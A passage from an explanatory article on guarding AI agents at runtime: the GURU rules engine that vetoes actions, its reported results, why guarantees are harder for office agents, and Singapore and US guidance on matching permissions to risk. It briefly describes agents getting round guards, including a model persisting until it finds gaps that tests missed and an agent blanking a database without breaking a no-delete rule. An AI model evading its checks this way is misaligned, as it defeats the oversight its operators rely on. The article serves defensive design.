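3. The rules engine checks each consequential action and its predicted effect against limits, units and preconditions. If several limits interact, a logic solver works out whether the action can satisfy all of them.
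4. If the action breaks a rule, the engine blocks it, ranks it lower, starts a fallback or refers it to a person, depending on how serious the rule is.
5. If the action passes, a validated program carries out the calculation and confirms or rejects the result.

To simulate airflow around an aircraft, for example, a learned agent might choose settings for the grid of small cells that the solver needs. Before the solver starts, the rules engine checks that the flight conditions have consistent units and that the grid meets quality thresholds.

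GURU extends Simplex from one controller to a hierarchy of agents. Grosvenor and colleagues contrast it with a harness, the software that gives a language model its tools, memory and checks. In many harnesses, the model that proposes an action, or a similar model, also judges the proposal and may make the same mistakes. They concede that the best harnesses also call outside checkers. But in GURU, the independent check can veto an action however good it looks in other ways.

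The workflow reportedly raised the share of simulations that reached a stable solution on unfamiliar aircraft shapes from under 1% to 74%, over 100 cases with one attempt each. In a live demonstration, it turned 18 images into aircraft shapes and ran 54 simulations at up to six times the speed of sound, using three computing systems. A learned model combined with validated orbit calculations scored highest of five methods for estimating collision risk in orbit, ahead of language models trained for the task. Retrieving stored knowledge and training agents for particular roles raised the success rate at operating a visualisation program from 55% to 75%.

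An earlier experiment measured the rules' contribution more directly. The researchers switched off one part of the system at a time while it made grids for 312 aircraft surfaces. The full system scored 98% on a measure of how well the grids captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft. Without the rules, it scored 85%. The score fell by 23 points with one of the learned parts switched off and by 18 with learned planning switched off.

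The rules clearly improved the grids, though less than either learned part did. But a bad grid mostly wastes computing time, so the experiment doesn't show how many dangerous actions the engine would stop. It also used an older grid generator, and all of these results come from the system's maker. A much better test of safety would be a system designed for a small nuclear reactor but not yet built, in which the engine would reject any command predicted to overheat the fuel.

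### Why guarantees are harder than for a car

GURU can use a validated physics solver to judge its proposals, but most office work has no such solver. The guard can stop a car before it hits a wall because engineers agree on what counts as a collision and can predict with a formula where each command will take the car. An agent that answers a company's email has neither advantage. Whether it may send a customer a discount, a medical detail or an apology depends on contracts, the law and what the customer already knows, and two careful managers might disagree about the apology. Without an agreed set of safe states, engineers can't calculate which states are recoverable.

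Describing the situation more explicitly helps only up to a point. Zheng and colleagues proposed a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose models. They acknowledge that in open surroundings the link between what a machine observes and the concepts in its description is often incomplete, and that better perception alone can't remove this uncertainty. An office agent has a similar problem if it relies on a rule that checks for a "confidential" label, because some confidential documents don't have one.

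Unlike a car, an agent can usually stop at once. But stopping doesn't undo what it has already done, and no fallback controller can retrieve an email that a customer has read, so the guard has to judge such an action correctly before it happens. Developers can make more actions reversible by holding outgoing email for ten minutes, keeping backups or having the agent work on a copy. Holding email helps only if a person or another program checks it in that time. Stopping halfway can also cause harm, for example if the agent has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another.

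Rules also tend to cover the form of an action, even when the harm depends on its meaning. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to delete customer records. An agent told to tidy the database could still replace every address with a blank without breaking any rule. Engineers could forbid that too, but they are unlikely to think of every way to ruin a database. A monitor that evaluates the purpose of a whole series of actions may catch more of these cases. But interpreting those actions usually requires another learned component with its own error rate, so the guard is no longer simple enough for engineers to prove correct.

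A model's persistence makes this problem worse. Without a proof like the one for the car, the evidence that an agent's guard works comes from tests with particular models. A later model may keep trying until it finds a gap those tests missed, as OpenAI's did.

Firm guarantees are still possible for narrow properties that a rule can state completely. If a payment tool caps spending at £500 a day, the agent can't spend more than that through the tool, whichever model it runs on. This holds only if the agent can't change or bypass the limit, and the limit doesn't ensure that the agent spends the £500 sensibly.

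### Matching permissions to risk

Official guidance focuses largely on limiting what an agent can access. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organisations assess each use in advance, based on factors such as how sensitive the data are, whether the agent can change them or only read them, and whether people can reverse its actions. Organisations should then limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy to suit the risk, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The framework also recommends testing, gradual deployment and monitoring, and warns that people may trust an agent too much.

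US guidance on agents in general was less developed at that time. In the same month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public how to secure agents, including how to restrict and monitor their access. Grosvenor and colleagues also cite a national security memorandum from June 2026, which requires AI in use to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable under rigorous testing. Those are goals for the finished system, so an organisation would still have to work out which permissions meet them.

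Grosvenor and colleagues find stricter expectations in work on nuclear power, aviation and space. They derive five requirements from this work: a validated reference that makes the decision, an independent check on every consequential action, explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs, a person who can override the system, and a documented development process. They acknowledge that their sources range from research papers to a proposed rule and don't form a single system of certification.

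Singapore's framework also emphasises human control and monitoring, but it covers many jobs for which no validated reference exists. Human approval therefore has to provide some of the protection that a solver provides in GURU, and it is a weaker safeguard if people approve out of habit. An organisation that follows the framework has good reason to rely first on limits that work without anyone's attention, and to save approval for actions those limits can't cover.

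The online shop could apply this approach as follows:

| Action | Can people undo it? | Suitable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Nothing to undo, unless the code leaks | Allow, with no outside network access |
| Edit a separate copy | Yes | Allow and keep a log |
| Put a repair live | The code, but not always the effect on customers | Require tests and approval |
| Pay a refund | Often not | Allow up to a limit per order and per day |
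| Delete customer records | Only from a backup | Forbid |

Setting permissions this way lets the shop give the agent more autonomy one action at a time. If the agent handles small refunds well, the shop could raise its refund limit from £20 to £50 and still forbid it to delete anything. That record would be weaker evidence that the agent could handle £500 refunds, which might attract fraudsters who hadn't bothered with small ones.
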